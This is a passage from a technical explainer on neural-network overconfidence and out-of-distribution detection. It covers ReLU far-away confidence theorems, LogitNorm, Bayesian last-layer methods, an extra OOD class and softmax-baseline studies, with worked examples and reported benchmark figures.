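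A more flexible density estimate can give a very different boundary. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each training point and averages the bumps within each class. With Gaussian bumps of standard deviation 0.5, the boundary for the seven points is at about 0.04, almost exactly at the maximum-margin boundary. With such narrow bumps, only the nearest points affect the density between the classes.

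The input $x = 5$ is in the wide gap between 1 and 9, which has no training data. The table compares the three classifiers at this input, with $w = 5$ for the maximum-margin one.

| Classifier | Boundary | $P(B)$ at 1 | $P(B)$ at 5 | Density at 5 | Density at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0 | 0.993 | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | none | none |
| Two Gaussians | 2.875 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
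| Narrow kernels | 0.04 | 0.9996 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.13 |

All three methods classify 5 as B. The kernel estimate is the most confident, because 5 is four units from the nearest B points and six from the nearest A point, and narrow bumps turn that difference into an enormous ratio between the class densities. But it also gives 5 a density about 50 trillion times lower than it gives 10, so $p(x)$ shows that the input is unfamiliar. The Gaussian model is the least confident, but its density is nearly the same at 5 as at 10 because it smooths over the gap. The maximum-margin classifier doesn't estimate a density, so it can't provide this check.

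### Does margin maximisation cause overconfidence?

Maximising the margin determines where the boundary lies, not how steeply confidence rises away from it, so it doesn't explain why classifiers are overconfident. A classifier with $w = 0.1$ has the same maximum-margin boundary as one with $w = 5$, but its confidence at $x = 5$ is only 0.62. A boundary at 0.9 leaves a tiny margin, yet we can still make the classifier as confident as we like by scaling up its weights. The steepness comes from the loss, which decreases as the weights grow for any boundary that separates the data.

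Overconfidence also occurs when there is no margin to maximise. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic regression is overconfident even when its model of the data is correct and there are far more examples than parameters. The classes normally overlap in that setting, so no boundary separates them completely.

An experiment with an explicit margin loss supports the same conclusion. Such a loss penalises a network only until the correct logit exceeds every other logit by a set amount. Spratling and Schütt (2025), in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, tested a version that concentrates on the largest remaining errors, using five image datasets and three architectures for each. Networks trained with it were better than cross-entropy networks at telling unknown classes from known ones in 14 of the 15 combinations,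 though their accuracy was about one percentage point lower on average. If aiming for a margin were the problem, this loss should have made detection worse. However, the standard multi-class margin loss, which also falls to zero once the margin is reached, gave no improvement over cross-entropy. Spratling and Schütt think training with it stops too early because the loss averages the few remaining errors with many zeros.

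Density-based classifiers can also produce extreme posteriors. At $x = 5$, the narrow kernel estimate was the most confident of the three classifiers. The equal-variance Gaussian model was the least confident there, but at $x = 100$ it gives odds of about $10^{44}$ to one in favour of B. Giving each class its own variance corrects the error at $x = 1$ by moving the main boundary to about 0.14. But B's Gaussian is wider, so its density exceeds A's again below $x = -5$. At $x = -10$, which is to the left of every A point, the model gives B a probability of almost 1.

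The density model's advantage is that it retains $p(x)$. Its density at −10 is more than 100,000 times lower than at −2, which would be grounds for rejecting an input at −10 whatever the posterior. This only works if the density estimate is good, and the Gaussian model's failure to capture the gap at 5 shows that it may not be.

Margin maximisation explains why where the data is dense can have no effect on a classifier's boundary. Adding more examples at 10 does not change the limiting boundary, and neither does leaving a gap at 5.

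### What weight decay and early stopping change

The theorems about infinite weights assume unregularised training that never stops. Weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared weights, makes the loss reach its minimum at finite weights. Practitioners also stop training after a fixed time or when validation results get worse.

In the seven-point example, adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to the average loss stops the weight at about 4.8 when $\lambda = 0.0005$, a common setting for image classifiers. The confidence at $x = 5$ is still within $4 \times 10^{-11}$ of 1. Stopping training at $w = 1$ would lower it to 0.993. Both measures limit how steep the confidence can become, but neither adds information about the gap.

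Early stopping can greatly improve calibration on familiar data. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies noisy labels in a model with at least as many dimensions as training examples, so that it can fit even the noise perfectly. If gradient descent stops at the right time, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. If it runs to convergence, the model's calibration error stays above a positive constant and its expected loss on new data goes to infinity. The theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, because the ideal time depends on the true parameters.

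Early stopping and weight decay also have similar effects. Wu and colleagues compare stopping after $t$ steps, with step size $\eta$, to adding a squared penalty of strength $1/(\eta t)$. The two resulting weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. On separable data, the penalized solution also approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks towards zero. With a fixed penalty, the boundary is generally different, and points farther from it keep some influence.

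Gronich and Vardi cite a related result for smooth models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW's limit points satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the size of the largest weight. The weights again stay finite, but the constraint does not depend on the density of the inputs.

### Normalising the logits

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, try to remove the reward for larger logits from the loss itself. They observed that the norm of the logit vector kept growing during training on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, although the network had only been trained on the former. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector $f$ by its own length before applying the softmax:

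$$L = -\log\frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\|f\|)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i/(\tau\|f\|)}}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ is a fixed temperature. The logits 4, 1 and 0 form a vector of length 4.12, and dividing by that length gives 0.97, 0.24 and 0, which are then divided by $\tau$. Tripling the logits to 12, 3 and 0 gives the same normalised values, and so the same loss. The network can now lower its loss only by changing the relative sizes of the logits.

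The temperature has to be small. With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, the loss can't go below 0.797 even for a perfect prediction, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used $\tau = 0.04$ for CIFAR-10, which lowers this minimum to practically zero.

"Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization" reports results for a 40-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using softmax confidence to detect images from six other datasets, including textures, house numbers and scenes. Average FPR95 fell from 49.5% with cross-entropy to 15.7% with LogitNorm, and AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.969. Accuracy barely changed, at 94.7%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, FPR95 fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, but on the scene photographs of Places365 it fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%. Using the energy of the cross-entropy network as the OOD score gave part of the CIFAR-10 gain without retraining,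 lowering FPR95 to 26.8%.

These test sets are mostly far-OOD. In the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report that LogitNorm on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.923 for near-OOD images and 0.967 for far-OOD images. Generalized ODIN, the method that builds a quotient into the network, reached 0.891 and 0.955.

Smaller logits alone don't explain the improvement. Wei and colleagues also trained a network with ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the logit norm. They measured the average logit norm on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, and the average FPR95 over all six OOD datasets.

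| Training loss | Logit norm, CIFAR-10 | Logit norm, SVHN | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with norm penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

The penalty shrank the logits for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, and detection got worse. With LogitNorm, the norm on familiar images was three times the norm on unfamiliar ones. This gap helps at test time because Wei and colleagues compute confidence from the unnormalised logits. The LogitNorm loss doesn't depend on the norm, so it doesn't directly reward the gap, which must come from how the network learns and generalises.

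LogitNorm also makes the raw probabilities far too low. Calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.2% to 67%, which implies an average confidence of only about 28% for a network that is right about 95% of the time. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.41%, slightly better than the 0.66% for cross-entropy after the same correction. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two types of collapse that LogitNorm causes in the network's feature vectors, and modifies the loss to avoid them.

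Spratling and Schütt doubt that normalisation is the main reason LogitNorm works. With a temperature as low as 0.04, the loss is almost zero once the correct logit is clearly larger than the others, so training on that example practically stops, as it would under a margin loss. In their experiments, LogitNorm and their own margin loss rejected unknown classes about equally well. Using the low temperature without the normalisation would test this explanation, but when they tried it with cross-entropy, training failed.

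## Why can confidence rise with distance from the training data?

A linear classifier's log-odds grow in proportion to an input's distance from the boundary, so it is most confident about the most distant inputs. Networks with ReLU activations can curve their boundaries around the training data, but far enough from that data they behave like linear classifiers, and their confidence almost always approaches 1 as the distance grows.

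### ReLU networks are linear in pieces

For a given picture, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its weighted sum of inputs through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, which amounts to a single affine map,

$$f(x) = Vx + a.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of logits, $V$ is a matrix with one row per class, and $a$ is a list of constants. Each pattern of on and off units holds throughout a flat-sided region of input space, and a finite network has finitely many such regions. This is also true of networks with convolutions, residual connections and pooling.

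Take a toy network with two ReLU units and a single number as input. The logit for class A is always 0, and the logit for class B is

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4).$$

This network has three regions. Below 0, both units are off and $g(x) = 0$. Between 0 and 4, $g(x) = x$, and above 4, $g(x) = 8 - x$.

| $x$ | Log-odds of B | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | tie | 0.5 |
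| 2 | 2 | B | 0.881 |
| 4 | 4 | B | 0.982 |
| 8 | 0 | tie | 0.5 |
| 20 | −12 | A | 0.999994 |

To the right of zero, confidence rises, falls back to 0.5 and then rises for good, in favour of the other class.

### Along almost every ray, one class wins

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost any input $x$, a ReLU network's softmax confidence at $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as the number $\alpha$ grows. Increasing $\alpha$ moves the input outwards along a ray from the origin.

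The proof begins by showing that the ray eventually stays in a single region. The regions are convex, so if one contains two points of the ray, it also contains every point between them. The ray therefore can't return to a region it has left, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, each logit is a straight-line function of $\alpha$. Write $v_k$ for the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$, and let $k^*$ be the class whose logit has the steepest upward slope, $v_{k^*} \cdot x$. Its probability is

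$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_{k^*}) \cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_{k^*}}}.$$

Each slope difference $(v_l - v_{k^*}) \cdot x$ is negative, so as $\alpha$ grows, every exponential approaches zero and the probability of class $k^*$ approaches 1.

This fails if two classes tie for the steepest slope, so the theorem assumes that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Different rows can still tie for particular inputs, but those inputs have zero volume, which is why the theorem says "almost any". Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless its output is constant anyway. The toy network violates it below 0, where both units are off, and its confidence stays at 0.5 however far left the input goes. For this to happen in a large network, every unit in some layer would have to be off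 at once, and the exception would cover only the region where they are off.

Temperature scaling can't help because it divides all the slopes by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. In the toy network, a temperature of 10 lowers the confidence at $x = 20$ to 0.77, but confidence still reaches 0.999994 by $x = 128$. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, since these inputs have high confidence.

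The theorem does not depend on the loss or the training data. Cross-entropy tends to enlarge the weights, which makes the slopes steeper, so confidence saturates at a shorter distance. Weight decay increases that distance, but any non-zero difference in slope gives the same limit.

### Radial basis functions have the opposite limit

For contrast, Hein and colleagues analysed radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples $x_l$:

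$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}.$$

Far from every training example all the bumps vanish. All the logits then approach zero, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. The theorem also gives the distance at which this happens. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example, and let $A$ be the largest value, over pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

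$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}.$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, all probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 beyond a distance of 2.64. Making the weights ten times larger increases this distance only to 3.04. Cross-entropy can train both kinds of network, so their limits differ because of the architecture.

The narrow kernel classifier in the seven-point example also used bumps, but it was extremely confident in the gap because it took ratios of their heights. An RBF network uses the bumps as logits, so its confidence depends on the differences between their heights, which shrink toward zero away from the training data.

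### How far is far away?

The theorem doesn't give a distance for ReLU networks, so Hein and colleagues measured one. For each of 10,000 images of uniform noise, they searched for the smallest scaling factor that raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. The networks had been trained with weight decay.

| Training set | Median factor | Above 95% confidence after projection to valid pixel values |
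|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The main objection to applying the theorem to images is that pixel values are bounded, here between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so no valid image is more than about 55 from the origin. A typical noise image is about 32 from the origin, and multiplying it by 8.1 moves it to about 259. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images because of this bound.

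The last column partly answers this objection. Projecting the scaled images back into the valid range sets every value above 1 to 1. At a factor of 8.1, this changes about 88% of the values and leaves the images almost white, with dark and coloured specks. These are valid inputs, and the networks were still highly confident about nearly all of them. But the theorem concerns the limit along a ray, and projection takes the input off the ray. The results therefore show that networks can be highly confident about meaningless valid images, but not that the theorem explains why.

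The theorem applies less directly to real OOD photographs, because they aren't training images multiplied by a large number and their pixels lie in the same range. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was lower on SVHN digits (0.80) than on CIFAR-10 test images (0.95). The theorem rules out any guarantee that confidence falls with distance, but it doesn't predict how often confidence will be high on a given set of photographs.

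### Networks that normalise their activations

Many networks rescale their activations between layers, and the effect on confidence depends on how they do it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values for one input and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the input by a large number then has little effect, because the standard deviation grows with it. If the layers before the normalisation have no constant terms, the confidence is exactly the same all along the ray. Batch normalisation uses a mean and standard deviation recorded during training, so at test time it is an affine map and the theorem still applies. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) also say, in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded, while batch normalisation may not.

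Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related result for regression, where the network predicts a number. They study infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. With at least one layer normalisation, the expected output stays below a fixed bound for all inputs. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. They also show that the bound depends on training as well as architecture, by constructing networks with layer normalisation in which some weights minimise the training loss but give arbitrarily large outputs.

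Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance on the larger proteins and those without it explained 31%, although both did almost equally well on small proteins. The researchers stress that bounded predictions can still be wrong, because some trends continue beyond the training data.

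Bounded logits don't imply low confidence either. If a classifier's log-odds can't exceed 10, its confidence can still reach 0.99995. The regression proof also requires finite training targets, whereas on separable data, larger logits can always lower the cross-entropy loss. Layer normalisation therefore stops confidence from rising all the way to 1 along a ray, but if confidence on an unfamiliar image starts at 99%, it can stay there.

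### Changing one feature at a time

The objection that inputs are bounded applies less to tables of measurements, such as medical records, where a single value can be far outside the training range. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to this case by scaling one feature and holding the others fixed. The input again eventually stays in one region of a ReLU network. If no entry of $V$ is zero there, every logit keeps rising or falling as the feature grows, the softmax saturates, and the uncertainty approaches a fixed level.

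Ulmer and Cinà prove this for four measures of uncertainty: softmax confidence, the variance of the predicted probabilities, the entropy of the average prediction, and an estimate of how much different networks disagree. The last three can combine the predictions of several networks, so the result also covers ensembles and methods that sample many sets of weights. They conclude that such methods can't reliably detect OOD inputs.

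This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the theorem, which rules out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance but allows it to level off at a high value. If half of an ensemble becomes certain of class A and the other half becomes certain of class B, the average probability of each class stays at 0.5 and the disagreement stays at its maximum, which would correctly flag the input as unfamiliar.

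Growing certainty is also sometimes desirable. Ulmer and Cinà give the example of a model that predicts mortgage default from past debt, which should learn that more debt means more risk. An applicant with ten times the largest debt in the training data is OOD, but "likely to default" may still be the right prediction, as in the two-Gaussian example.

### Averaging over the last layer's weights

One remedy is to average predictions over a Bayesian distribution of weights instead of using one trained set of weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that doing this for the last layer is enough in two-class problems.

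Their method starts from a trained network. It gives the last layer's weights a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu$ is the trained weights. The covariance $\Sigma$ comes from the curvature of the training objective, so weights that the data determine poorly get a large variance. Write $\phi$ for the feature vector of the input. Averaging over the Gaussian approximately replaces the log-odds $\mu^\top\phi$ with

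$$z = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the decision boundary doesn't move. Near the data, the variance term $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ is small and the prediction changes little. Far away, $\phi$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and so do both the numerator and the square root, which means that $z$ levels off. The limiting confidence is at most

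$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. With a single feature, a trained weight of 1 and a variance of 1, the limit is 0.83.

The proof covers only two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested the method on more than two. For inputs far from the training data, they used uniform noise multiplied by 2,000.

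| Training set | OOD inputs | Average confidence, ordinary → Bayesian | AUROC, ordinary → Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far-away noise | 98.7% → 17.4% | 0.109 → 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | far-away noise | 99.5% → 5.9% | 0.028 → 0.999 |
| MNIST | far-away noise | 100.0% → 99.9% | 0.001 → 0.096 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 62.5% → 45.9% | 0.958 → 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 53.5% → 42.7% | 0.788 → 0.804 |

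The method practically solves the far-away problem on both CIFAR datasets but fails on MNIST, where a more compute-intensive version that covers all the layers reached an AUROC of 0.973. The ranking barely improved on SVHN photographs. This suggests that logits that keep growing far from the data are not the main reason ordinary classifiers miss realistic OOD images. Some of the benefit on noise may come from tuning, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance of the prior partly so that the network would be uncertain about uniform noise.

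The benefit shrinks as the training set grows. When Li and colleagues applied the last-layer method to a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made detection worse, until it was close to the ordinary network's. We would expect this from the formula for the limit, because the variance of the weights typically falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, and a lower variance raises the limit. In the single-feature example, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 0.83 to 0.9999999.

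A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), avoids this problem far from the data by adding a random function to each logit, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units. The function's variance is negligible near the training data but grows with the cube of $\alpha$ instead of the square. The numerator of $z$ still grows like $\alpha$, but the denominator now grows like $\alpha^{1.5}$, so $z$ goes to zero. With $C$ classes, confidence tends to $1/C$. The method doesn't update this prior variance on the training data, so a larger training set doesn't remove it.

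The gains on ordinary OOD datasets were again modest, at least for CIFAR. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged an FPR95 of 38.9% over five OOD datasets, and the last-layer method lowered this to 29.8%. The extension gave 29.6% when its variance was tuned only on familiar images and 24.2% when the tuning also used noise images.

### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid and colleagues deal with the growing logits by adding one that grows faster. Their method, PreLoad, adds an extra class for OOD inputs. Write $G(x)$ for the feature vector. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of its entries, while the logit of the extra class uses their squares:

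$$z_{\text{OOD}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, G_i(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0.$$

Suppose the feature vector has a single entry $t$, the largest ordinary logit is $5t$, and the extra class's logit is $0.1t^2 - 10$. At $t = 2$ the ordinary logit is larger (10 versus −9.6), but at $t = 100$ the extra class's logit is larger (990 versus 500). Rashid and colleagues prove that with this construction no ordinary class can reach a limiting confidence of 1, whatever the architecture. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one on identical rows, the probability of the extra class tends to 1 along almost every ray.

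The squares determine the classifier's behavior only far from the training data, so Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images to make it useful closer in. They compared PreLoad with an extra class that has an ordinary logit, and with outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give uniform probabilities on the same images. The table gives FPR95 for noise multiplied by 10,000 and the average FPR95 over six more realistic test sets, two of which are also noise.

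| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, far away | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 20% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 25.9% |

PreLoad rejected all the far-away noise, as the theorem predicts. On the realistic test sets it did about as well as the ordinary extra class, so the improvement there seems to come from having an OOD class and images to train it on, rather than from the squared logit. Outlier exposure greatly reduced the errors on realistic CIFAR-10 tests but still accepted all the far-away noise, so the two problems are largely separate.

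How well an extra class works near the training data depends on the images used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

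## How often does softmax confidence fail, and why does it often work?

How often a classifier is confident about unfamiliar images depends largely on how the images were chosen. A search for images that raise its confidence can find some above 99%. Photographs from an unrelated dataset usually get lower confidence than familiar ones, so softmax confidence is a useful but unreliable way to detect unfamiliar images.

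### Fooling images and the softmax baseline

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images with an evolutionary algorithm, which altered images at random and kept any change that raised a network's confidence in some class. They ran it on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and on a digit classifier trained on MNIST. One version changed pixels independently, starting from noise. Another changed a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

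Within 50 generations, the MNIST network gave at least 99.99% confidence to unrecognisable images for every digit. AlexNet was harder to fool with pixel noise. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. Its median confidence on patterned images reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

Many of the patterned images contained some feature of the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. An image can score highly without showing the whole object if it has the features that separate that class from the others. Retraining the MNIST network to recognise fooling images as an extra class didn't solve the problem, because the search kept finding new ones.

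Hendrycks and Gimpel instead measured confidence on inputs that nobody had optimised, and proposed using confidence as a baseline for detection. The text rows below come from a network that labels each word's part of speech.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
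| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.88 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| MNIST | printed letters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Newswire text | tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| Newswire text | weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

As with the uniform noise, average confidence was often high and the ranking still good. Weblogs were the hardest case, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that weblog text is unusually close to the training text.

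Ranking only partly reconciles these results with the fooling images, since an image at 99.99% confidence will outrank many real digits. The studies also chose their images differently. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the highest confidence they could find among all possible images, while Hendrycks and Gimpel averaged over samples that nobody had picked for being difficult. A classifier can have low confidence on most unfamiliar images and still be very confident on some. Those images matter most when someone is trying to deceive the classifier.

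### Ambiguous familiar inputs and clear-cut unfamiliar ones

More recent networks still accept many unfamiliar photographs. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models, including ResNets, vision transformers and ConvNeXts, on new classes from the larger ImageNet database, close-up textures, and photographs of plants and animals. With softmax confidence as the score, FPR95 averaged 66.5%. The average was also above 60% when the score was the largest logit, the energy, or the entropy of the probabilities.

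A confidence threshold wrongly rejects familiar inputs that are ambiguous and wrongly accepts unfamiliar inputs that the network assigns to one class with high confidence.

The ImageNet pictures with several valid labels, mentioned earlier, are familiar but ambiguous. Uncertainty was appropriately much higher on them than on other ImageNet pictures, which made them hard to distinguish from new classes. The AUROC of about 0.6 comes from a subset chosen for its ambiguity, so it shows where the method fails rather than how well it works on ImageNet as a whole.

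Striped textures show the opposite error. All the logit-based scores did about as well as guessing on them, and a ResNet-50 was highly confident about many of them. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was distributed almost exactly as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two well.

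Ambiguous familiar pictures also let more unfamiliar ones pass, because they lower the confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures. An FPR95 of 66.5% means that about two thirds of the unfamiliar pictures passed this threshold, but the networks may have been only moderately confident about many of them.

Li and colleagues found similar error rates in BART, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same threshold, the model accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which combines questions with Wikipedia text. The high SNLI rate is less of a problem because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. This is covariate shift, and most detection researchers would want the model to answer.

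### Why unfamiliar images often land between the classes

These failures are frequent, but less so than with an uninformative score, which would have an FPR95 of 95%. Pearce and colleagues attribute the information in softmax confidence to how trained networks arrange their classes and which features they keep.

Ignoring constants, each logit is the length of the feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Pearce and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a regularised cross-entropy loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length and point as far from each other as possible. The angle between any two is 120 degrees with three classes and about 96 degrees with ten. The training examples of each class form a tight cluster along that class's vector. Measurements of trained networks roughly matched this arrangement,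 although related classes, such as breeds of dog, tended to be closer together.

Spreading the classes evenly enlarges the low-confidence region between them. To test whether this affects OOD detection, Pearce and colleagues froze the last-layer weights of a small network in different arrangements and trained the rest of it on three MNIST digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case. With pictures of clothing as OOD inputs, only the evenly spread arrangement and the ordinary trainable weights gave a high AUROC. Two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they detect OOD inputs because of their last layer.

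An unfamiliar image also has to land in the low-confidence region. Training encourages a network to keep features that separate the known classes and discard the rest. An image of something else usually contains few of those features, which makes its feature vector shorter, or contains them in an unusual combination, which makes the vector point between classes. Pearce and colleagues summarise both effects in an approximate formula for $K$ classes:

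$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\|\phi\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)}}.$$

Here $\|\phi\|$ is the length of the feature vector and $\theta$ is its angle to the closest class's weight vector, which has length 1. For ten classes, the formula gives these values:

| Length of feature vector | $\cos\theta$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.980 |
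| 5 | 0.95 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.702 |

The formula is exact only when the classes are evenly spread and the feature vector points straight at one of them, so the rows with a cosine of 0.5 are approximate.

To demonstrate the filtering effect, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels, then showed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each digit contained noisy traces of that digit. The sample covered only about one in 18 quadrillion possible patterns, and a directed search could well find worse cases. But the result fits what Nguyen and colleagues saw in their patterned images. In both experiments, high confidence tended to go with the features that separate classes, whether or not the rest of the object was there.

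### Which failures the last layer could fix

Pearce and colleagues also investigated why detection fails. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small image datasets and used the other four as out-of-distribution inputs. Scoring inputs by the entropy of the softmax probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.884, while scoring them by the estimated density of their feature vectors gave 0.926.

They attribute the 4.2 points gained to two weaknesses of the softmax: it is highly confident in regions of feature space without training data, and it confuses unfamiliar inputs with ambiguous ones. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have practically the same feature vectors, so no score computed from those vectors can tell them apart.

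Overlap accounted for more than the softmax on CIFAR-100 (17.5 points versus 2.0) but less on Fashion-MNIST (1.5 versus 9.7). This split is correct only if the density estimate was accurate, because any error in it would count as overlap.

Pre-training seemed to remove most of both problems. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on one of five specialised datasets reached an average AUROC of 0.995 with the softmax entropy and almost 1 with the density. This was an easy test, though, because the datasets included satellite images, pets and flowers, which hardly resemble one another.

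### Outputs that drift towards a constant

A network without access to its input would minimise its average training loss by always giving the same output. With cross-entropy, the best constant output is each class's share of the training set, which is 10% per class for CIFAR-10. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that outputs move towards this constant as inputs become less like the training data.

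They tested this on eight image and text datasets, with three loss functions. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data and recorded how well the classifier did. They then measured how far the main network's outputs were from the best constant output. The more unusual the test set, the closer the outputs generally were to that constant.

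Their explanation resembles the filtering effect. The weights in later layers respond mainly to a few directions in feature space, and familiar inputs lie largely along those directions. Less of an unusual input's signal gets through each layer, so the network's constant terms increasingly determine the output. When Kang and colleagues computed the output from these constant terms alone, starting at one of the last layers, it closely matched the best constant. Networks trained to predict a mean and a variance predicted a larger variance on unusual inputs, as the hypothesis implies, so the outputs don't simply shrink towards zero.

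The evidence has several limits:

- All the shifts were covariate shifts, such as noise, sketches or unfamiliar subtypes of a known class. None of the tests involved new classes.
- The measurements are averages over whole test sets, so individual images can go the other way.
- For the dataset of product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network got wrong. Those would probably have had lower confidence anyway.
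- Adversarial images of digits, altered slightly to cause mistakes, moved outputs away from the constant. So did adding speckled noise to face photographs in a network that predicts age, possibly because it mistook the texture for wrinkles.

The drift can also stop far short of the constant. With 100 equally common classes, the constant would be 1% for each, but Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-100 network averaged 77% confidence on Gaussian noise. Even a complete drift can produce high confidence. If 95% of the training images in a medical dataset are benign, the best constant output is 95% "benign". None of this conflicts with the theorem on distant inputs, which concerns images scaled far beyond valid pixel values.

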